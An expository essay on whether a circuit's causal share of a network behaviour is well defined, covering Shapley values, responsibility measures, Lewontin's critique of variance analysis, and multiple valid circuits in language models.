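In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied multi-perturbation analysis to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer contains eight alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. One expert in the first layer had an exceptionally high value on every task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16% from a baseline of 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer caused no significant drop.

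They then ranked all 256 experts by their Shapley value for arithmetic and tested the ranking on school math problems. The intact model solved about 65% of the problems. Removing the 40 highest-ranked experts reduced accuracy to zero. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced it by 14%, about as much as removing a single top expert. A group of experts can therefore matter even when each member has a low Shapley value.

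### Synergy and redundancy between heads

An average can hide how much a component's contribution varies. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, chose 10 heads from the IOI circuit and ran GPT-2 small with all 1,024 combinations of intact and mean-ablated heads. Each head has 512 contexts, one for every combination of the other nine. The table shows how much restoring a head increases the logit difference.

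| Head | Group | Smallest gain | Gain with the other nine ablated | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.27 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −1.21 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.82 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.22 | 0.37 | 1.51 |

Aghilar and colleagues call the smallest gain from restoring a head its unique contribution. The baseline is the gain from restoring the head while the other nine stay ablated. Redundancy is how far the gain can fall below this baseline, and synergy is how far it can rise above it. Head 8.6 helps in every context, but nearly four times as much in the best one as it does alone. Restoring head 9.6 can lower the logit difference by 1.21, even though that head copies the right name in the intact model.

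Synergy measures how strongly two attention heads reinforce each other, and redundancy measures how strongly they replace each other. For induction and S-inhibition heads, the average synergy was 0.383 and the average redundancy only 0.003, as expected if the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' signal. The duplicate token head and the induction head had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy, which fits their role as two routes for the same signal. Pairs of name movers had an average synergy of 0.272 and an average redundancy of 0.165. These figures describe the most extreme contexts, so they don't show how a pair behaves in a typical one.

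Aghilar and colleagues argue that one signed number per pair cannot represent such relationships. In their main example, the right answer is 1 if an odd number of three binary inputs are 1. Knowing only one or two of the inputs does not help predict the answer. All single-input and pairwise terms are zero, so the whole effect is a three-way interaction. Some published measures of pairwise interaction therefore give zero for every pair, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of 1/4 or −1/4.

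Some researchers estimate synergy without interventions. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks attention heads by statistics of their activity. Adding noise to the parameters of the most synergistic quarter of heads harmed performance considerably more than adding it to random heads or to the most redundant ones. This suggests that activity alone can help locate important heads. Bouchaffra calculated interactions from which tokens the heads attended to, and found that groups of three heads in the first layer of GPT-2 had negative interactions. These interactions therefore describe the information the heads share, not their joint effect on the output.

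### Degree of responsibility

Shapley values divide an amount, but some questions are about an outcome that either happens or doesn't. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each winning vote was decisive. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote was, yet it seems wrong to say that none of them contributed. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

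where k is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on the cause in question. The outcome must still occur after those changes as long as the cause is in place. Anything that isn't a cause has a responsibility of 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch sides before one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. The 11 responsibilities add up to 11/6, so they are not shares of the victory. The Shapley value would give each voter 1/11.

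Suppose the outcome in the toy network is a score of at least 8. Removing P leaves a score of 9, so the outcome does not depend on P in the intact network. Removing B first leaves the score at 10, but removing P then lowers it to 4. One other part must be removed before the outcome depends on P, so P's responsibility is 1/2. R's is 1, because removing R alone lowers the score to 6. These values depend on the threshold. If it were 9.5, P's responsibility would be 1.

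By the same reasoning, B's responsibility is also 1/2, since the outcome depends on B once P is gone. In a similar case discussed by Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. A causal model that records only who threw treats them alike. Adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle gives Suzy a responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0, because Billy's rock never hit anything. In the toy network, adding a variable for the points that B actually contributes would likewise reduce B's responsibility to 0.

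P's responsibility stays at 1/2 in this fuller model only if the researcher rules out holding B's contribution at zero while P is missing, a combination that could never happen in normal operation. If the researcher allows it, the score depends on P without any other change, and P's responsibility is 1. Experiments that freeze backup heads at their usual outputs create this situation.

The measure agrees fairly well with ordinary judgments. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things, describes experiments in which the measure was better at predicting how participants assigned responsibility within a group than a test of whether each person's action alone changed the result. This supports using the measure to explain a decision to people, but not to determine how many points a component contributes.

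### Objections to the Shapley value

Shapley values depend on partial networks that never run in normal use. Half of the orders averaged to get P's 3.5 points add P before B, although the intact network always includes B. In a real model, most subsets leave out a large part of the network, and Ghorbani and Zou could stop their passes early because small subsets don't work at all. All the problems of inserting unnatural values therefore apply, often to thousands of components at once.

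Defenders of Shapley values can reply that every causal measure compares the intact network with an altered one, and that removing a single component is just the smallest alteration. Removing one component at a time also misses the joint effect of components that can replace each other. Ghorbani and Zou found that the filters with the highest Shapley values for a class mattered more for recognizing it than the filters with the largest effects when removed individually. This supports using Shapley values to choose which components to remove together, which is a different task from measuring what each one does in the intact network.

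The credit given to idle components is harder to defend. B receives 2.5 points although removing it from the intact network changes nothing. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) shows the same problem with three variables. X₂ is a noisy copy of X₁, X₃ is a noisy copy of X₂, and the quantity to be predicted is a noisy copy of X₃. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ add no information about that quantity. But the Shapley values are 2/6 for X₁, 5/6 for X₂ and 11/6 for X₃, so the two redundant variables get 39% of the credit.

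Zheng and Raskutti propose taking a component's smallest contribution over all orders instead of its average. In the toy network this gives 4 for R, 1 for P and 0 for B, the same as the removal effects, so half of the score goes unassigned. The method also assumes that a component which adds nothing in one context still adds nothing after more components join. An AND gate violates this assumption. Each input adds nothing alone, so both get a minimum of zero, even though the output needs both. They suggest applying the method to attention heads and circuits, but the IOI heads that depend on one another's signals probably violate the assumption too.

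Crediting substitutes is useful for some purposes. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* gives the example of an orchestra's string section. Removing one violinist has little effect because the other players can cover, but the performance would suffer badly without the whole section. Shapley values give each player a little credit and the section a large total. Similarly, P and B in the toy network together receive the 6 points that the network loses when both are removed.

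However, the violinists are all playing, while B is inactive. The Shapley value cannot reflect this difference because it uses only the scores of subsets. If B could supply 6 points instead of 5, P and B would be interchangeable in every subset, and each would get 3 points even though P supplied all 6. To tell them apart, we need information about what happened inside the network on that input, such as the extra variable that reduces Billy's responsibility to zero.

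Shapley values also depend on how researchers divide the network into components. Suppose that P consists of two heads and produces a plan only if both are present. If researchers treat P as one component, it gets 3.5 points and B gets 2.5. If they treat the heads as separate components, each head gets 1.33 points, for a total of 2.67, and B gets 3.33. P's share falls from 35% to 27%, although the network hasn't changed, because B is more likely to come before P is complete when the two heads are placed in the order separately.

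A researcher can prevent this by dividing the credit among groups first and then among the members of each group, which keeps P's share at 35% however many heads it contains. But the researcher must then choose the groups. The four conditions determine a unique division only after the researcher has fixed the list of components and the score for every subset, and the components of a language model could be heads, neurons, features or whole layers.

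## Whether a causal share is a well-defined quantity

The choice of components is one of several that a researcher makes before calculating a share, and different choices can give very different numbers for the same network. A skeptic can conclude that there is no such thing as *the* share of a behavior that a circuit controls. The argument has five premises:

1. Shares require parts that add up to a whole.
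2. The components of a network interact, so the causal facts alone do not determine how to divide the whole among them.
3. Every measured effect compares a component with some reference state, such as zero or an average, and no reference state is neutral.
4. Nothing in the network determines which units to divide it into.
5. Several different circuits can fit the same evidence equally well.

A share would depend on something besides the network if the first two premises were both true, or if any one of the others were true.

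### Contributions that add up

Biologists have had a similar dispute about genes and environment. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, an observer can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man only mixes mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to credit some inches of a person's height to genes and the rest to environment.

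Two invented workers, Ana and Ben, show where the difference lies:

| Task | Both work | Only Ana | Only Ben | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying bricks | 50 bricks | 30 bricks | 20 bricks | 0 |
| Lifting a load too heavy for one person | 1 load | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ana adds 30 bricks whether or not Ben is working. Effects like this are additive, meaning each cause makes the same difference regardless of the others. The shares are then 60% for Ana and 40% for Ben whether we measure them by removing a worker, letting a worker carry alone, or taking the Shapley value. With the heavy load, removing either worker loses 100% of the result, while either one alone achieves 0%. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, by Millière and Buckner, describes an account on which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y with everything else held fixed. Both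 workers cause the lift by that definition, but it doesn't specify how much each contributes.

People divide responsibility for joint results, and a court may split damages between two parties who caused a loss together. This seems to count against the first premise, but people can divide responsibility without measuring causal contributions. An employer might pay the two lifters equally because of a rule about fairness, not a measurement of the lift. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) proposes an account of partial responsibility based on partial causal contribution. Such an account still needs a way to determine how large the contributions are when neither cause achieves anything alone.

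A better objection is that the workers' forces do add up. A physicist could measure the force each worker exerts and find that Ana bears 60% of the weight and Ben 40%. Sober (2010) begins *Apportioning causal responsibility*, an essay from 1988, by asking whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question has an answer in classical physics because one law gives the gravitational force, another gives the electrical force, and the two forces add. If gravity supplies 3 units and electricity 1 in the same direction, gravity's share is 75%. If they pull in opposite directions, gravity's share is 150%, much as a name mover's share can exceed 100% when other heads lower the logit difference.

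The portions in direct logit attribution resemble these forces, but they leave out most of the influence of components such as the S-inhibition heads, which act like the man mixing mortar. The forces also don't measure how much the lift depended on each worker, since Ben bears less of the weight than Ana but the load would stay on the ground without him.

### Dividing the variation instead

Statisticians have a way around the problem of dividing one person's height. They divide the differences in height across a population, using the analysis of variance. In Lewontin's notation,

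Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Y is one individual's height, μ is the population average, G is the average for everyone with the same genes, and E is the average for everyone in the same environment. GE is the interaction, and e is whatever remains. The share attributed to genes is the variance of G divided by the total variance.

Lewontin objected that this share describes a particular population at a particular time. Suppose plant variety A grows to 20 cm in cool fields and 40 cm in warm ones, while variety B grows to 30 cm in both. A farmer plants equal numbers of each variety in every field.

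| Plants in cool fields | Genes | Environment | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% | 26% | 26% |

The plants respond to temperature in the same way in the second row, yet the share of genes rises from 0% to 47%. The shares also do not predict how the variance changes when a source of variation is removed. In the first population, planting only variety A removes all genetic differences but doubles the variance in height from 50 to 100.

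Lewontin allowed an exception for cases where warmth adds the same amount to every variety's height. The difference between varieties is then the same in all fields, and the analysis can recover it. But the shares of variance still depend on the population of plants. If variety A grows to 20 cm in cool fields and 30 cm in warm ones, and B grows to 30 cm and 40 cm, genes account for 50% of the variance when half of the plants are in cool fields and 74% when nine tenths are. Similarly, a network component's share of the variation in an output depends on the prompts.

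Not everyone drew Lewontin's conclusion that the analysis of variance was useless for studying causes. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts that it makes no sense to divide credit in a single case, but thinks one factor may well be responsible for more of the variation in a population. Northcott objects to using the analysis of variance to measure this and proposes an alternative in another article. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, traces the disagreement between Lewontin and the philosopher Neven Sesardic partly to different concepts of genetic causation.

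Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's own examples do not clearly separate effects, such as the extra height of plants in a warm field, from measurable factors, such as temperature. The distinction matters for networks too. Mean ablation of a head may do little damage because the head's output hardly varies, or because the variation has little effect on later layers. A researcher can tell which by setting the output to a very different value.

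Lewontin thought biologists should study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. Researchers can't compile one for complex human traits because they can't raise the same person in several environments. Interpretability researchers can compile the equivalent for a small set of network components by removing each combination of them in turn and running the network. The table shows the effect of each removal, whether or not the effects divide neatly into shares for each component.

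### Twelve neurons and two reference states

The second premise is also a matter of degree, since some components hardly interact. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, that affected its answers to two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz zeroed all 4,096 subsets of these neurons and measured the right option's logit minus the wrong one's. Adding up the neurons' separate effects predicted this difference almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), so each neuron has a nearly definite share of the group's effect under zero ablation.

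Zeroing all 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 lowered the margin by 24%. But when Yavuz gave the neurons the values they take on other capital questions, the margin hardly moved. Their values are nearly constant: they typically differ from their average by 0.12, while their typical size is 2.53. The model depends on this constant signal, though less than on the super weight, and Yavuz found no evidence that the signal helps select one capital over another.

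Under the third premise, the causal facts don't determine whether the group's share is 27% or about 0%. Zero represents a neuron that contributes nothing, but later layers may never have received zeros from these neurons in training. Values from other questions are more natural, but they leave the constant signal in place. Mean ablation does too, and it also had almost no effect.

One reply is that the researcher's purpose determines the reference state. A researcher who wants to delete the neurons to make the model smaller needs the 27% figure, while one who wants to know whether the neurons carry information about the question needs the result of resampling. This is a good reply to the claim that the choice is arbitrary, but it implies that neither number is a property of the neurons alone.

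Near-additivity can also be limited to the conditions tested. Lewontin warned that studying a narrow range of environments usually misses much of the interaction that a wider range would reveal. A group of neurons that looks additive on questions about capital cities might interact on other prompts.

### The choice of units

If effects are additive, a group's contribution is the sum of its members' contributions, so it doesn't depend on how the network is divided. The fourth premise therefore matters most when components interact. Even then, removing a fixed set of heads does the same damage whether a researcher treats them as one planner or as several components. Splitting the planner therefore leaves its removal share unchanged, although it changes the planner's Shapley value.

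The choice of units still affects which parts end up in a circuit. A search over individual neurons can select three neurons from an MLP block, whereas a search over blocks must include or exclude the whole block. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define an interpretation of a network relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because they found that omitting the level leads to pathological definitions of when two interpretations are equivalent.

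Their main proposal suggests that we can still establish some facts about mechanisms without a full description. To compare two models, they create variants of each by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. They then check whether a model's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other model. A score near 1 means this comparison can't distinguish the models.

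The first test of the method used hand-built transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They implemented six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count its entries. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 with one another on average, but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms. On indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 models scored 0.73 with one another and Pythia models scored 0.92, but the score between the two families was 0.13. This is in line with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

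This is evidence that two networks can share a mechanism even if nobody has described it. But the IOI comparison relied on circuits that other researchers had already found, so those researchers' choice of units affected which variants Sun and Toneva could make. Knowing that two models work the same way also doesn't show how much of either model's output the mechanism controls.

### Several circuits for one behavior

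A share also needs an owner, and the fifth premise casts doubt on whether the evidence picks out one circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the problem with a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B. The output is

Y = A or B

so Y always equals X, and either copy is enough. To test a circuit, a researcher sets every component outside it to 0. The last two columns show what happens when the researcher also sets one component to 1 while the input is 0. An intervention on a component outside the circuit has no effect on the circuit's prediction.

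| Circuit | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, three circuits match the network perfectly: "A only", "B only", and the circuit with both copies. Choosing the smallest leaves "A only" and "B only", and no further preference for simplicity can decide between them, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. Choosing the smallest also rules out the circuit with both copies, which is the only accurate description of the mechanism.

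Interventions on single components do distinguish the candidate circuits. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the network's output to 1, which rules out "B only", and setting B to 1 rules out "A only". More generally, if some circuit answers every question correctly, adding questions can only reduce the number of circuits that fit. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions will separate the candidates, because a second pathway may operate only in some contexts.

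Identifying the circuit still doesn't determine how to divide the output between copies A and B. Removing either copy changes nothing because the other produces the whole behavior alone. The Shapley value assigns half to each because they are interchangeable, but these results are equally compatible with any other split.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such ambiguity in trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that gave the right answer on all the test data when run alone. On average, they found 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 interpretations in total.

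Richer tests still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues also started from two possible algorithms for XOR and used interchange interventions to look for where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fit perfectly, in a total of 159 different arrangements.

The ambiguity grew with network size. As the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, excluding networks where the search found none. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

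These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. The circuit count includes any part of the network that gives the right answers, so a circuit and a slightly larger version of it can be counted separately, like "A only" and "A and B" above. Interpretations may also differ in only one minor gate. But some candidates describe different algorithms, which would give different predictions about a modified network.

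### Many sufficient groups in language models

In a second experiment, Yavuz looked for alternatives in three pretrained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions required two steps. For example, to answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model must identify Simba as the main character and then answer "Scar". Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a question whose answer was "Simba", which made "Simba" score higher than "Scar". Across all questions and models, replacing the values of 12 chosen neurons reversed the model's preference in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing those of random neurons never did.

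Testing every subset showed that the whole group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that reversed the preference had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each reversed it. Finding that a group of neurons changes the answer therefore shows that the group is sufficient, but it does not show that the group is the only one or that all its members are needed.

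But the same mechanism can produce either overlapping or separate groups. Suppose 12 neurons each lower the margin by 1 point, with no interaction. If the margin is 4.5, any five neurons reverse the preference, and the 12 neurons contain two separate groups of five. If the margin is 6.5, a reversal takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must overlap. Yavuz found a similar pattern, with separate groups in 13 of 15 cases with margins below 4 but only 4 of 13 cases with larger ones. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data. An additive model also described most of the variation between subsets, although the subsets' effects were about 20% smaller than the sum of their neurons' individual effects.

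In the invented case, each neuron has a definite share of the joint effect, one-twelfth, even though many groups of neurons are sufficient. With the two copies of X, interventions identify one circuit, but there is no definite way to divide its output. Non-uniqueness therefore casts doubt on whether a particular circuit is *the* one responsible for a behavior, but the doubt about whether a responsible circuit has a definite share comes from interaction.

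Each of Yavuz's searches covered only 12 preselected neurons, and patching in values from an unrelated question also lowered the margin considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption. Yavuz also cites Chen and colleagues, who found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, all of them sparse and faithful.

### Stating the choices, and judging the number by its use

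Someone who accepts all five premises can still report a share relative to a stated intervention, set of inputs, measure of behavior and choice of units. "Zeroing these 12 neurons lowers the average margin on these ten questions by 27%" is definite, and anyone with the model can check it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a similar view of explanations in general. Its proposed score for an explanation e is

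L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the answers are. Once the researcher has chosen the questions, the admissible explanations and D, the best score is a fact about the network. There may still be a tie, in which case the researcher should report all the explanations that share it.

For the 12 neurons, this approach gives two definite shares, 27% under zero ablation and about 0% under resampling. These don't contradict each other, just as a passenger can be at rest relative to a train and moving relative to the ground. But physicists can convert one speed into the other, whereas nobody can calculate a resampling share from a zero-ablation share, so a reader who knows only the first knows almost nothing about the second. Researchers can also make choices that favor the answer they prefer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*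 acknowledges that its framework doesn't prevent this, and asks researchers to report their choices.

A pragmatist would care less about how a share is defined than about what it predicts. Méloux and colleagues consider this view as a response to their own findings, since an explanation may be useful for prediction or control without being unique. The 27% is a good prediction for deletion, since it is close to the 24% that Yavuz measured on new questions, but a very poor one for what happens when the neurons take values from another question.

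Lewontin described the same mistake in genetics. A trait can have a heritability of 100%, meaning that genes account for all of its variation in a population, yet a simple change in the environment can still alter it completely. This is why inherited disorders of metabolism can be treated. A causal share can likewise be reliable for one kind of change and useless for another, so a pragmatist has to specify the change in advance.

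A number that looks useful should also be compared with what the method could produce by chance. The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing many locations. The paper reports a related problem in BERT, an early language model. Classifiers trained on its activations detected whether film reviews were positive much more accurately than guessing would, but the results at every layer were statistically indistinguishable from results on copies of the model with random weights.

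### Control as selection

Because a network can depend on a component that does not steer it, such as the super weight, another reply to the skeptic is to measure control by the range of outputs that a component can select. The philosopher James Woodward calls a cause specific, in one sense, if its different states lead to many different states of the effect. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned this idea into a quantity using information theory:

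specificity of C for E = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect, in bits, when someone sets the cause C at random. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. H(E | Ĉ) is the uncertainty that remains once the setting is known. They applied the measure to coding DNA and other factors in a simple model of how cells produce mRNA, the molecule that carries a gene's sequence to the machinery that makes proteins.

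Suppose a network has a selector with four equally likely values, each producing a different answer, and a support component whose value is normally constant. Without the support component, the network produces only filler.

| How the researcher sets the components | Selector | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Selector varies, support stays at its normal value | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Selector varies, support is off half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

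In the first row, the measure correctly separates the component that chooses the answer from the one that is merely needed. The 12 neurons would likewise have almost no specificity if a researcher varied them only within their normal range on capital questions. But in the second row the two components score the same, although the network has not changed. Griffiths and colleagues state that specificity is undefined without a probability for each state of the cause, so this reply to the skeptic brings back the problem of the reference state as a problem of choosing those probabilities.

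Restricting the settings to values that occur on ordinary inputs is a reasonable solution for most purposes, and it keeps the support component at 0 bits. Biologists similarly distinguish instructive causes from permissive ones, such as a protein whose presence merely allows a body part to form. Calcott's *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (2017) uses measures of this kind to clarify the distinction. *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (2019) argues that his account misses one of Woodward's notions of specificity, and combines two information measures instead. Weber's *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* argues that the difficulties Griffiths and colleagues found in singling out genes as especially specific causes can be overcome.

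Specificity also measures what a component can select rather than how often it changes the output. A chess network's planner might be able to produce any of 30 moves when a researcher rewrites its plan, yet recommend the same move as the heuristics in nearly every real position. Its specificity would be high, but removing it would rarely change the move. Someone worried about what the planner might do with a bad objective would want to know its specificity, while someone estimating its influence on past games would want to know how often removing it changes the move.

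The specificities of interacting parts don't add up when measured in bits, either. In the network with two copies of X, suppose X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the researcher sets A at random while B copies X as usual. A's specificity is then 0.31 bits, and by symmetry so is B's. If the researcher instead sets both copies at random and independently, their joint specificity is 0.81 bits, 0.19 bits more than the sum of their separate specificities.
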